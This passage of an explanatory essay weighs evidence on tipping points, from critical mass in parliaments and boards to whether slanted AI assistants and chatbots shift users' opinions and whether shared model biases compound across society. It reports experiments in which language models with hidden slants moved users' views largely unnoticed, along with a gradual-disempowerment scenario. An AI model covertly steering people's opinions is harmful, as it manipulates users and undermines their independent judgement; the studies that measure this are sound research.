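But Kanter observed only a skewed group, in which women were a small minority. Her article doesn't compare workplaces with 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent women, so it can't show where conditions improve, or whether they improve suddenly. It also isn't clear that numbers alone caused the saleswomen's difficulties. In *The Glass Escalator* (1992), the sociologist Christine Williams found that men in nursing and other mostly female professions often received advantages, including pressure to move up into better-paid posts. If being rare were the whole problem, these men should have had the same difficulties as the saleswomen.

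Thirty percent became a policy target anyway. In 1990 the United Nations Economic and Social Council called for women to hold at least 30 percent of leadership positions by 1995, and the UN's 1995 women's conference in Beijing repeated the figure. Campaigners for quotas argued that women needed a critical mass before they could make a difference. In Britain, business leaders founded the 30% Club in 2010 to get more women onto company boards.

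The political scientist Drude Dahlerup questioned the idea of a "critical mass" in *From a Small to a Large Minority* (1988), written when women held around 30 percent of the seats in several Nordic parliaments. The term comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once there is enough fissile material. Dahlerup doubted that politics works this way. She found that much had changed as more women entered Nordic politics, but she could not tie the changes to any particular percentage. Women's numbers had grown alongside wider social changes, such as the growth of the women's movement and of women's employment.

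Drude Dahlerup suggested looking for "critical acts" instead of a fixed share. These are acts that improve the minority's position and make further change easier, such as recruiting other women, introducing quotas and setting up equality agencies. Even a small minority can do these things if it has the will and resources, and a large one may not do them.

Centola and colleagues cite Dahlerup's article for the hypothesis that 30 percent is needed, and say their own result agrees well with studies of gender conventions in organisations. This agreement adds little support, because Kanter had not tested the figure and Dahlerup doubted it.

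In *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (2008), Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook argue that many researchers had read Kanter and Dahlerup as promising that women would transform politics once there were enough of them, although neither had made so simple a claim. Childs and Krook recommend studying "critical actors", the people who start reforms or encourage others to support them. Critical actors may be men, and there need not be many of them. In Granovetter's terms, they have low thresholds, so the outcome depends more on who they are and what the people around them would do than on the share of women in the chamber.

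### Looking for a step in parliaments

In *Does a Critical Mass Exist?* (2002), Donley Studlar and Ian McAllister tested whether women's representation grows faster after passing a certain share, as one would expect if a critical mass made politics tip. They studied elections in 20 industrialised democracies since 1950 and found no such share. Women's representation rose gradually, and electoral systems and other political conditions helped explain the differences between countries. This is one of the few studies to test directly for self-reinforcing growth, though it covers how many women win seats, not what they achieve in office.

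In *Critical Mass Theory Revisited* (2005), Kathleen Bratton studied the state legislatures of California, Illinois and Maryland between 1969 and 1999, a period that began when they had very few women. Even as tokens, women sponsored more bills on women's interests than men did, and they were generally about as successful at getting their bills passed. The difference between women and men did not widen as the number of women grew. These results count against the claim that women in a small minority must keep quiet or fail. They are weaker evidence about the laws a legislature passes, because ten women can introduce more bills than two even if each behaves the same way.

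Better evidence on cause and effect comes from India, which reserved the leadership of a third of village councils for women, with the villages chosen at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). Councils that had to have a woman leader invested more in the public goods that local women had asked for, such as drinking water. The study shows that women can affect policy without first reaching a threshold share of the council, because one woman in a powerful position changed its decisions. It doesn't rule out a threshold among ordinary members, since it didn't vary the share of women among them.

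*Point Break* (2022), by Kendall Funk, Hannah Paul and Andrew Philips, used machine learning to relate the share of women in national legislatures to government spending on education, health and defence. Without assuming any particular shape for the relationship, they found that it was nonlinear in all three areas, which they interpret as evidence of critical mass effects. They suggest that there may be a range over which women's numbers matter most, and perhaps a level beyond which more women make little further difference. The study is a useful challenge to the sceptics, but countries with more women in parliament also differ from others in wealth, welfare systems and attitudes, and these differences could explain the nonlinear pattern. Such a pattern also doesn't show a tipping point unless the change itself causes further change.

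### The decision rule can matter as much as the numbers

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker report an experiment with 94 five-person groups in which they varied the number of women from zero to five. Each group discussed how to divide money that its members would earn in a later task. Some groups had to decide by majority vote and others unanimously.

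In *The Silent Sex* (2014), Karpowitz and Mendelberg report that when men outnumbered women in five-member groups, the women spoke much less than an equal share under majority rule. The gap closed only when women made up four of the five members. Under unanimity, outnumbered women spoke about as much as the men did, because the group needed their agreement and could not outvote them. Unanimity also helped men when they were the minority.

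In the experiment, the share of women needed for equal participation ranged from 20 to 80 percent, depending on the group's decision rule, which any committee can change. Replacing one man with a woman in a group of five raises the share of women by 20 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a sharp change at 30 percent. But it shows that the same share of women can have quite different effects under different rules. A committee that cannot recruit more women soon might get some of the benefit by requiring broader agreement.

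### Three women on a board

The most specific threshold claims come from research on company boards. In *Critical Mass* (2008), Alison Konrad, Vicki Kramer and Sumru Erkut reported interviews with 50 women directors, along with some chief executives and company secretaries. Many said that a lone woman struggled to be heard, two fared better, and with three it became normal for women to speak and lead. These accounts are good evidence of what directors experienced, but the study did not measure each board before and after it appointed a third woman, so it cannot show that the third made more difference than the second.

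In *Women Directors on Corporate Boards* (2011), Mariateresa Torchia, Andrea Calabrò and Morten Huse studied 317 Norwegian firms and linked having at least three women directors, but not just one or two, to more organisational innovation. This pattern could also arise if innovation increased steadily with each woman director, without a jump at the third. Suppose each woman adds 1 point to a firm's innovation score, and a difference must reach 2.5 points to be statistically significant. The expected effects of one, two and three women are then 1, 2 and 3 points, and only the last is significant. To test for a jump, researchers would need to check whether the third woman adds significantly more than the first or the second did.

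In *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance* (2013), Jasmin Joecks, Kerstin Pull and Karin Vetter examined 151 German companies from 2000 to 2005 and found a U-shaped relationship. Firms with a few women on their boards did worse than firms with none, and only those with more than about 30 percent women did better. This is a more interesting result, because a straight line cannot both fall and rise. But 30 percent is only the point at which the curve climbs back to its starting height. If performance changes with the share of women, x, as

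−ax + cx²

then it returns to its starting level at x = a/c and is lowest at half that share. A return at 30 percent implies a low point at 15 percent, and nothing abrupt happens at either. Successful firms may also find it easier to recruit women directors, a problem that the researchers tried to allow for but that is hard to remove without an experiment.

The average effect may also be too small for researchers to see its shape. In *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (2015), Corinne Post and Kris Byron combined 140 studies. Firms with more women on their boards had slightly higher accounting returns but almost no difference in stock market performance. When an effect is barely detectable, researchers need far more data to tell whether it jumps at a certain share or grows gradually.

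The laboratory results are good evidence that thresholds exist when people gain mainly by matching one another, but the location of the threshold depends on the setting. Evidence for one general number is weak, and the studies of parliaments and boards do not establish a jump at 30 percent. A board about to reach that share may have good reasons to appoint another woman, but it should not count on her appointment having a much larger effect than the previous one.

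## How far do slanted AI systems move the people who use them?

In the naming experiment, the push came from a few committed people inside the group. A slanted AI system works more like advertising, because it reaches many people separately and at the same time. Experiments on individual users measure b, the direct push that such a system gives people before they influence one another.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

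*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first demonstration that a slanted AI system can shift its users' views on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested text from GPT-3, a language model that had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, and 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

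In a survey soon afterwards, 45 percent of people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

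Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two further experiments that several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran with 2,582 people in total. In the first, some participants wrote about standardised school tests with an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the 30 percent or so who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

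The second experiment recorded people's views weeks beforehand, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them about the slant did not reduce the shift. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

An assistant may influence people partly by choosing what they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,290 writing sessions. An assistant that favoured social media mostly suggested topics such as global connections and access to news, while one critical of it suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness.

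### Chatbots with a political leaning

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8 percent of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved a similar amount the other way.

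The other task concerned obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Both biased versions of the chatbot shifted opinions on topics that conservatives usually support, except among Republicans using the conservative version, who may already have agreed with it. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people to the left without any instruction to take sides.

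About 54 percent of people who used a biased version recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, though the sample was small. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, which averaged five exchanges.

Companies don't usually instruct their chatbots to favour a party, so any bias most users encounter is more likely to be mild and unintended. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots that had not been instructed to persuade. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The chatbots tended to give answers more favourable to Biden, but the conversations could also have changed some minds by prompting people to think harder about their choice.

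Evidence on whether awareness helps is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that, in three experiments on classification tasks, warnings made people less likely to adopt a model's systematic error. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot correcting economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This kind of pushback depends on people suspecting a bias, and most users of the slanted writing assistants did not.

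### Persuasion on purpose

In the largest experiments, researchers instructed the AI to change people's minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

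*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments with 6,923 people, which compared newer models with elite debaters and professional fundraisers, among others. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

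The AI also persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence more for the fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable when participants decided again how much to donate about four and a half months later.

These figures are a poor estimate of how far a mild slant would move users' opinions, because the persuaders spent several minutes arguing for one conclusion with paid participants. The figures do show that a short conversation can change opinions considerably, and that most of the change fades.

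### Does a stronger slant move people further?

None of these experiments varied the strength of the slant in steps, so they cannot show whether the effect on users is proportional to the slant. Jakesch and colleagues used only strong slants, and Fisher and colleagues list testing only one degree of bias as a limitation.

There is some indirect evidence. *Hidden Persuaders* reports that neutral voters moved further towards Biden when the chatbot's answers leaned further towards him. However, voters who were warming to Biden may have asked questions that drew more favourable answers. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more.

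The clearest evidence is about how many claims a persuader makes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages in their 2026 study, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Across all their groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. On these figures, each doubling adds about 2.6 points, so going from 40 claims to 80 adds no more than going from 10 to 20. Near a threshold, one would expect each extra claim to add more than the last. But making more arguments for one side is different from leaning further towards it, so this is limited evidence about slant.

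Repeated exposure may matter more than one long conversation. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points, 40 percent of the effect remains a month later, and the person has another such conversation every month. The effect measured just after each conversation would rise from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and level off at 16.7. The calculation is the same as for the social multiplier, with memory in place of social influence. The real total could be higher, because the longer follow-up suggests that some of the effect fades more slowly. It could also be lower if later conversations repeat familiar arguments.

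Testing a mild slant would also take far more people. In the social media experiment, favourable suggestions outnumbered unfavourable ones by at least 80 in every 100. An assistant that split its suggestions 55 to 45 would have about an eighth of that slant. If the shift were proportional to the slant, it would be about 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, researchers would need roughly 21,000 people in each group, compared with the 500 or so that Jakesch and colleagues had.

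### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one popular assistant leaned left and another leaned right by the same amount, their effects on average opinion could cancel out, but biases in the same direction would add up even if people used many different products.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues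 also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that pattern has continued, today's stronger models may be more alike than the ones in these studies.

Suppose people are spread evenly over m models, whose biases vary with a standard deviation of σ around zero and have a correlation of ρ with one another. The standard deviation of the average bias is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

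If σ is 2 points, the average bias of ten models is typically about 0.6 points when their biases are independent and about 1.5 points when ρ is 0.5. Adding more models would bring the average close to zero if the biases are independent, but it would stay above 1.4 points if ρ is 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview, but when each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is desirable, because good models should agree about unsuitable applicants.

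People and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, so shared mistakes on exam questions do not prove a shared political slant. Potter and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested 18 models and found that they generally favoured Biden over Trump. Because such biases lean the same way, they would not cancel out across users.

### Groups of language models

The main experimental evidence that small biases can have disproportionate effects on a group comes from groups of only AI agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had copies of a language model play a version of the naming game. The copies met in random pairs, scored points for choosing the same name and remembered only their recent meetings. Each group settled on a shared name without central direction.

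The agents settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them on their first move. The bias appeared only after the agents had met others and held different histories in memory. When the researchers added agents that always used an alternative name, a large enough minority could overturn the established one. The minority's required size depended on the language model and the name the group already used.

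A group can be more biased than its members appear to be. Suppose agents at first choose names A and B equally often. After two agents match, each repeats its name. After a mismatch, each chooses B 60 percent of the time. In a large group, the share choosing B rises from 50 percent to 55, then 60, and passes 99 percent after about 22 rounds. If agents choose B only 51 percent of the time after a mismatch, B still takes over, but it needs about 230 rounds to reach 99 percent. A smaller bias slows the change but leads to the same outcome, so the final share choosing B is not proportional to the size of the bias.

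The general warning also applies to people, because testing them individually can miss a bias that appears only when they interact. The winner-takes-all result depends on more specific conditions, namely that the agents are copies with the same leaning, that they have no reason to prefer a name except to match each other, and that nobody outside the group influences them.

If 10 percent of the group in the example always choose A and another 10 percent always choose B, neither name takes over. A leaning of 51 percent then raises the share choosing B to about 54 percent, and a leaning of 52 percent raises it to about 58 percent. Interaction still amplifies the bias, but doubling the bias roughly doubles the shift. People may behave like the agents when they choose a spelling or a messaging app mainly to match others, but they have more reasons to differ when deciding what they think about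 the death penalty.

### From a short session to a whole population

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that widespread use of the same biased model could shift a whole population's position. The writing experiments measured effects on individuals, usually within minutes. Large social media experiments are closer to ordinary life because researchers changed what people saw for weeks or months.

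In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 American election. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility towards the other party. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave other Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones over the same three months. This greatly changed the posts they saw but had no detectable effect on their polarisation.

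Other experiments did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how many hostile partisan posts 1,256 users of X saw over ten days. Showing fewer made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more made them feel about 2 points colder. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that moving X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some political opinions to the right over seven weeks, but moving users the other way did not produce a comparable shift to the left. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the switch. This is a form of persistence, but in individuals' feeds rather than in a whole society.

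These results are a reason not to estimate a national shift by multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users. But the platform experiments could also miss part of the effect, because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals while most of their friends' feeds stayed the same. If the response slope were 0.5, meaning that people shift half as far as those around them, changing everyone's feed would move opinion about twice as far as the direct effect on one person. If people pushed back against a visible change in those around them, the total effect could be smaller than the direct effect.

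To measure the total effect, researchers would need to randomise whole communities, as the Honduran trials did with villages. They could give each school or workplace an assistant with no slant, a mild slant or a slant twice as strong, then track opinion for a year, including among people who never used the assistant.

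## Should we expect mild shared AI biases to have proportional effects?

Until researchers compare whole communities that use mildly slanted assistants with those that use strongly slanted ones, forecasts of a shared bias's effect must rest on an assumption. Forecasters can assume that the effect is proportional to the bias and ask for evidence before accepting a threshold, or they can assume that small biases compound because many people and institutions rely on similar systems and on one another.

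### The case for each expectation

The case for proportional effects draws on evidence about human groups. The social multiplier can enlarge a push while keeping the response proportional, and researchers have seldom found response slopes above 1. People also differ widely in what would move them, and visible changes often provoke pushback. Predicting that a 1-point slant will transform a society therefore requires evidence that a threshold exists and that the society is near it.

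*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for compounding. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these contributions, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Remedies such as state support can also backfire, because people who depend on the state have less leverage over it.

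Such links could turn a small loss of human influence into a much larger one. Suppose the economy and politics each have a response slope of 0.5, so that a 1-point loss in either grows to 2 points, and each point lost in one also directly costs 0.4 points in the other. An initial 1-point loss in the economy then grows to 5.6 points there and causes a 4.4-point loss in politics. If the link strengthens to 0.5, the losses grow without limit. A researcher who studied the economy and politics separately would miss this danger, because each is stable on its own.

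Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have found such a threshold. They list "thresholds or tipping points" among the questions that need research. The cause they describe, replacing human work and judgement across a society, is also much larger than a slight slant in a chatbot's answers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, on the view that small disruptions accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This describes a scenario and does not measure how the effect varies with the size of the disruptions.

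Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only positive feedback and leave out the opposition that AI would provoke. This is slightly unfair, because they do discuss regulation and other checks, though mainly to argue that these may fail. But Jedlička does not expect proportional effects either. He thinks social conflict could make the future branch, reverse or jump, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause abrupt social change before the technology arrives. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

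### What sharing does without a threshold

A shared bias can do harm even if nobody influences anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate something, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. High and low guesses mostly cancel, so the average is typically off by only 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. If everyone also picks up a 1-point bias from the same assistant, the average shifts by 1 point, however many people take part. That shift is small compared with a typical person's error, but about three times the group's random error. If the bias doubles to 2 points, the shift doubles too.

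AI forecasts show how little extra copies can add. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this, with n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and ρ was about 0.68.

Switching to a different company's model may not help much. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 8 percent of the typical error,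 whereas averaging three independent forecasts would remove 42 percent.

Some of that correlation comes from Spiro measuring error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who answer "50 percent" to every question will always have identical errors, even if neither is biased. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the general point that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the analyst thinks independent models would do, and on which models and questions the analyst compares.

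Spiro also looked for signs that AI biases had reached people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For every 10 points by which the AI models' forecast differed from the crowd's, the crowd's forecast moved about 0.2 points towards the models', after adjusting for the crowd's movement towards the right answer. The true figure could plausibly lie between −0.3 and 0.7. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, so other people may copy AI more.

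### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, shows that sharing an algorithm can do more harm than its average accuracy suggests. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each rank candidates using either their own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can rationally choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people overall than if both had used recruiters.

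Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time, and each recruiter does so 50 percent of the time. Otherwise they rank her too low to be hired. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her 70 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, she has two independent chances and gets a job 75 percent of the time. But neither firm wants to give up the algorithm, because if its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 35 percent chance of hiring her with the algorithm and 32.5 percent with its own recruiter.

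This loss does not involve a tipping point, and later work limits how large it can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the 2021 model to any number of firms. It proves that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible combination of choices. The guarantee requires that the advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. As systematic bias breaks this condition, the guarantee weakens gradually, and in the extreme it disappears. The guarantee only limits the worst case, so it does not show that actual losses grow in proportion to the bias.

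Raghavan now sees less danger in monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that it is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This partly answers the worry raised by Kim and colleagues' simulation, in which shared models left more applicants without any interview. Hedden and Raghavan accept that relying on one algorithm loses information that several different ones would provide, but point out that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

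According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), earlier research on monoculture has mainly described correlated errors and their effects on society. That research gives good reasons to worry about shared errors, but these would hold just as well if the effects were proportional.

### Elections with sharp results

A shared bias can have roughly proportional effects even when each outcome is all-or-nothing, as in an election. Suppose the margin between two parties follows a bell curve across elections, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. A shared bias that moves every margin 1 point towards one party changes the winner only when that party would otherwise have lost by less than a point, which happens in about 7.9 percent of elections. A 2-point shift changes the winner in about 15.5 percent, so doubling the shift almost doubles the expected number of changed results.

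This happens because the margins vary by much more than the bias. If their standard deviation were only half a point, a 1-point shift would change 47.7 percent of the results, and a 2-point shift would change only about 50 percent, because the favoured party would already win nearly every election after a 1-point shift. Variation between elections smooths the expected effect, much as variation in drivers' limits smoothed the response to parking charges.

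Uncertainty about a tipping point can have a similar effect on a forecast. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a society responds smoothly to a certain nudge, by 1.5 points, and a 10 percent chance that it also has a second stable state 60 points away. If the second state exists, the nudge has a 2 percent chance of carrying the society there and otherwise moves it 1.5 points. The expected shift is then

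0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 1.5) = 1.62 points

which is only slightly above 1.5. If the nudge doubles, and both the smooth response and the chance of tipping double with it, the expected shift rises to 3.23 points, again almost exactly twice as much.

If the original nudge instead had a 20 percent chance of reaching the second state, the expected shift would be 2.67 points, and the possibility of tipping would account for nearly half of it. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether the society has a threshold and how close it is to crossing it. In the 2 percent case, the average also hides a 1 in 500 chance of a 60-point change. People may care about that risk most, and a planner might reasonably spend a lot to avoid it.

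### A slant in what people tell one another

The closest direct study of the question is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI systems that edit the messages people send to one another. The researchers had nine language models from five families write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the meaning of each person's text, but the models still shifted the opinions it expressed, mostly in similar directions across families. For example, the models made posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism.

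Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a social network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view, with weight λ, and the edited views of their contacts. Editing turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the one opinion that the system leaves unchanged and m is below 1. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the population's average opinion shifts by

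B × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

where B is the average shift from editing everyone's original opinion once. This is the social multiplier again, with a slope of m(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the slope is 0.63 and the final shift is about 1.9 times B. Moving ν twice as far from the population's original average doubles the final shift. If the system instead pulls twice as hard towards the same ν, so that m falls to 0.8, B doubles but the final shift grows by only 68 percent, because heavier editing weakens people's influence on one another.

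The formula shows that a network can amplify a bias while keeping the response proportional. It cannot show that real societies behave this way, because its assumptions always keep the slope below 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits based on those of a real model. When 60 percent of users had their posts edited, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average one-off bias. It was largest where opinion had been almost evenly divided. Topics with larger biases generally had larger shifts, but the pattern is not consistent enough to rule out a range of biases over which the shift rises steeply.

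### Where the default is weakest

The evidence supports assuming, as a starting point, that mild slants have proportional effects when they reach people with varied opinions. This assumption is fragile when the response slope is close to 1. With a slope of 0.95, a 1-point push produces a 20-point shift, while a slope of 1.05 would tip the group, and few social surveys are precise enough to distinguish these slopes.

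An unnoticed bias, like that of the slanted writing assistants, also meets less resistance than a public campaign would. It might therefore tip a group that an equally strong public campaign could not, unless journalists or researchers exposed it in time.

The total effect of repeated nudges levels off if the effect of each one fades, as in the example of monthly chatbot conversations. But if the effects don't fade, or if each new model is slightly more biased than the last, the total keeps growing and could reach a distant threshold. In the earlier example with a bell curve of thresholds, a campaign gained little for a long time and then tipped nearly everyone. Years of small effects are therefore weak evidence that the effect of the next nudge will be small too.

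A bias could also grow by feeding back into the AI systems that produced it. The Debrief quotes the psychologist Tali Sharot on a "potential snowball effect" in which AI amplifies tiny biases in its training data and then makes its users more biased. Their writing may in turn become training data. Suppose a new model multiplies any slant in its training text by 1.5, and 40 percent of that text carries the previous model's slant. Each generation then inherits 0.6 points of slant for every point in the previous one. If each generation also picks up 1 new point, the total levels off at 2.5 points. If the share of such text exceeds two-thirds, the slant keeps growing until something stops it.

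Even this runaway growth would at first be proportional, because a slant that started twice as large as another would stay twice as large in each generation. The growth would stop being proportional later, when the slant approached its maximum and small and large starting biases led to the same result. Developers can also break the loop. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, some of which can easily imitate it. Companies now usually modify their products to prevent this.

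The default expectation of proportional effects is weakest for groups of AI agents that mainly interact with one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that such groups keep an opinion until outside pressure reaches a critical level, then switch abruptly. They can stay in the new state after the pressure has gone, so the switch can also meet the persistence requirement for a tipping point. The paper's equation for predicting these tipping points is of the same kind as Brock and Durlauf's, in which strong conformity and similar tastes produce two stable states. Copies of one model are likely to have much more similar tastes than people do. If institutions hand more decisions to groups of such agents, evidence about human opinion will become a poorer guide to outcomes.

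### Proportional effects can be large

A proportional response can still do serious harm. In a country with 200 million adults, a 1-point shift in support for a policy means 2 million people have changed sides. In the election example, the party favored by a 1-point bias would win about 58 of every 100 elections instead of 50. A shared bias would also keep helping the same party, whereas ordinary campaign mistakes hurt different parties at different times.

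One company can also change the bias for all its users at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, using 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's claims supported the post's position more than half the time when the post opposed abortion rights, but only 35 percent of the time when it supported them. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

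### What should change the expectation

The clearest evidence against the default assumption of proportional effects would come from a trial in whole communities where doubling a mild slant much more than doubled the shift in opinion. Researchers could then remove the slant and see whether some communities kept their new opinions while others, which had shifted slightly less, returned to their old ones. A social multiplier that rose from year to year would be an earlier warning, because the multiplier grows as a group approaches a tipping point.

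Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much widely read content people still write. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people. To test the compounding argument, researchers would also need to estimate how much a change in one area, such as company profits from AI, affects another, such as legislation. Developers could test the training loop more directly by measuring the same slant in successive models trained with and without earlier models' output.

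If communities given slants of 1, 2 and 4 units all shifted by about 1.5 times the direct effect on individuals, and moved back when the slant ended, those measurements would strengthen the default expectation of proportional effects over that range.
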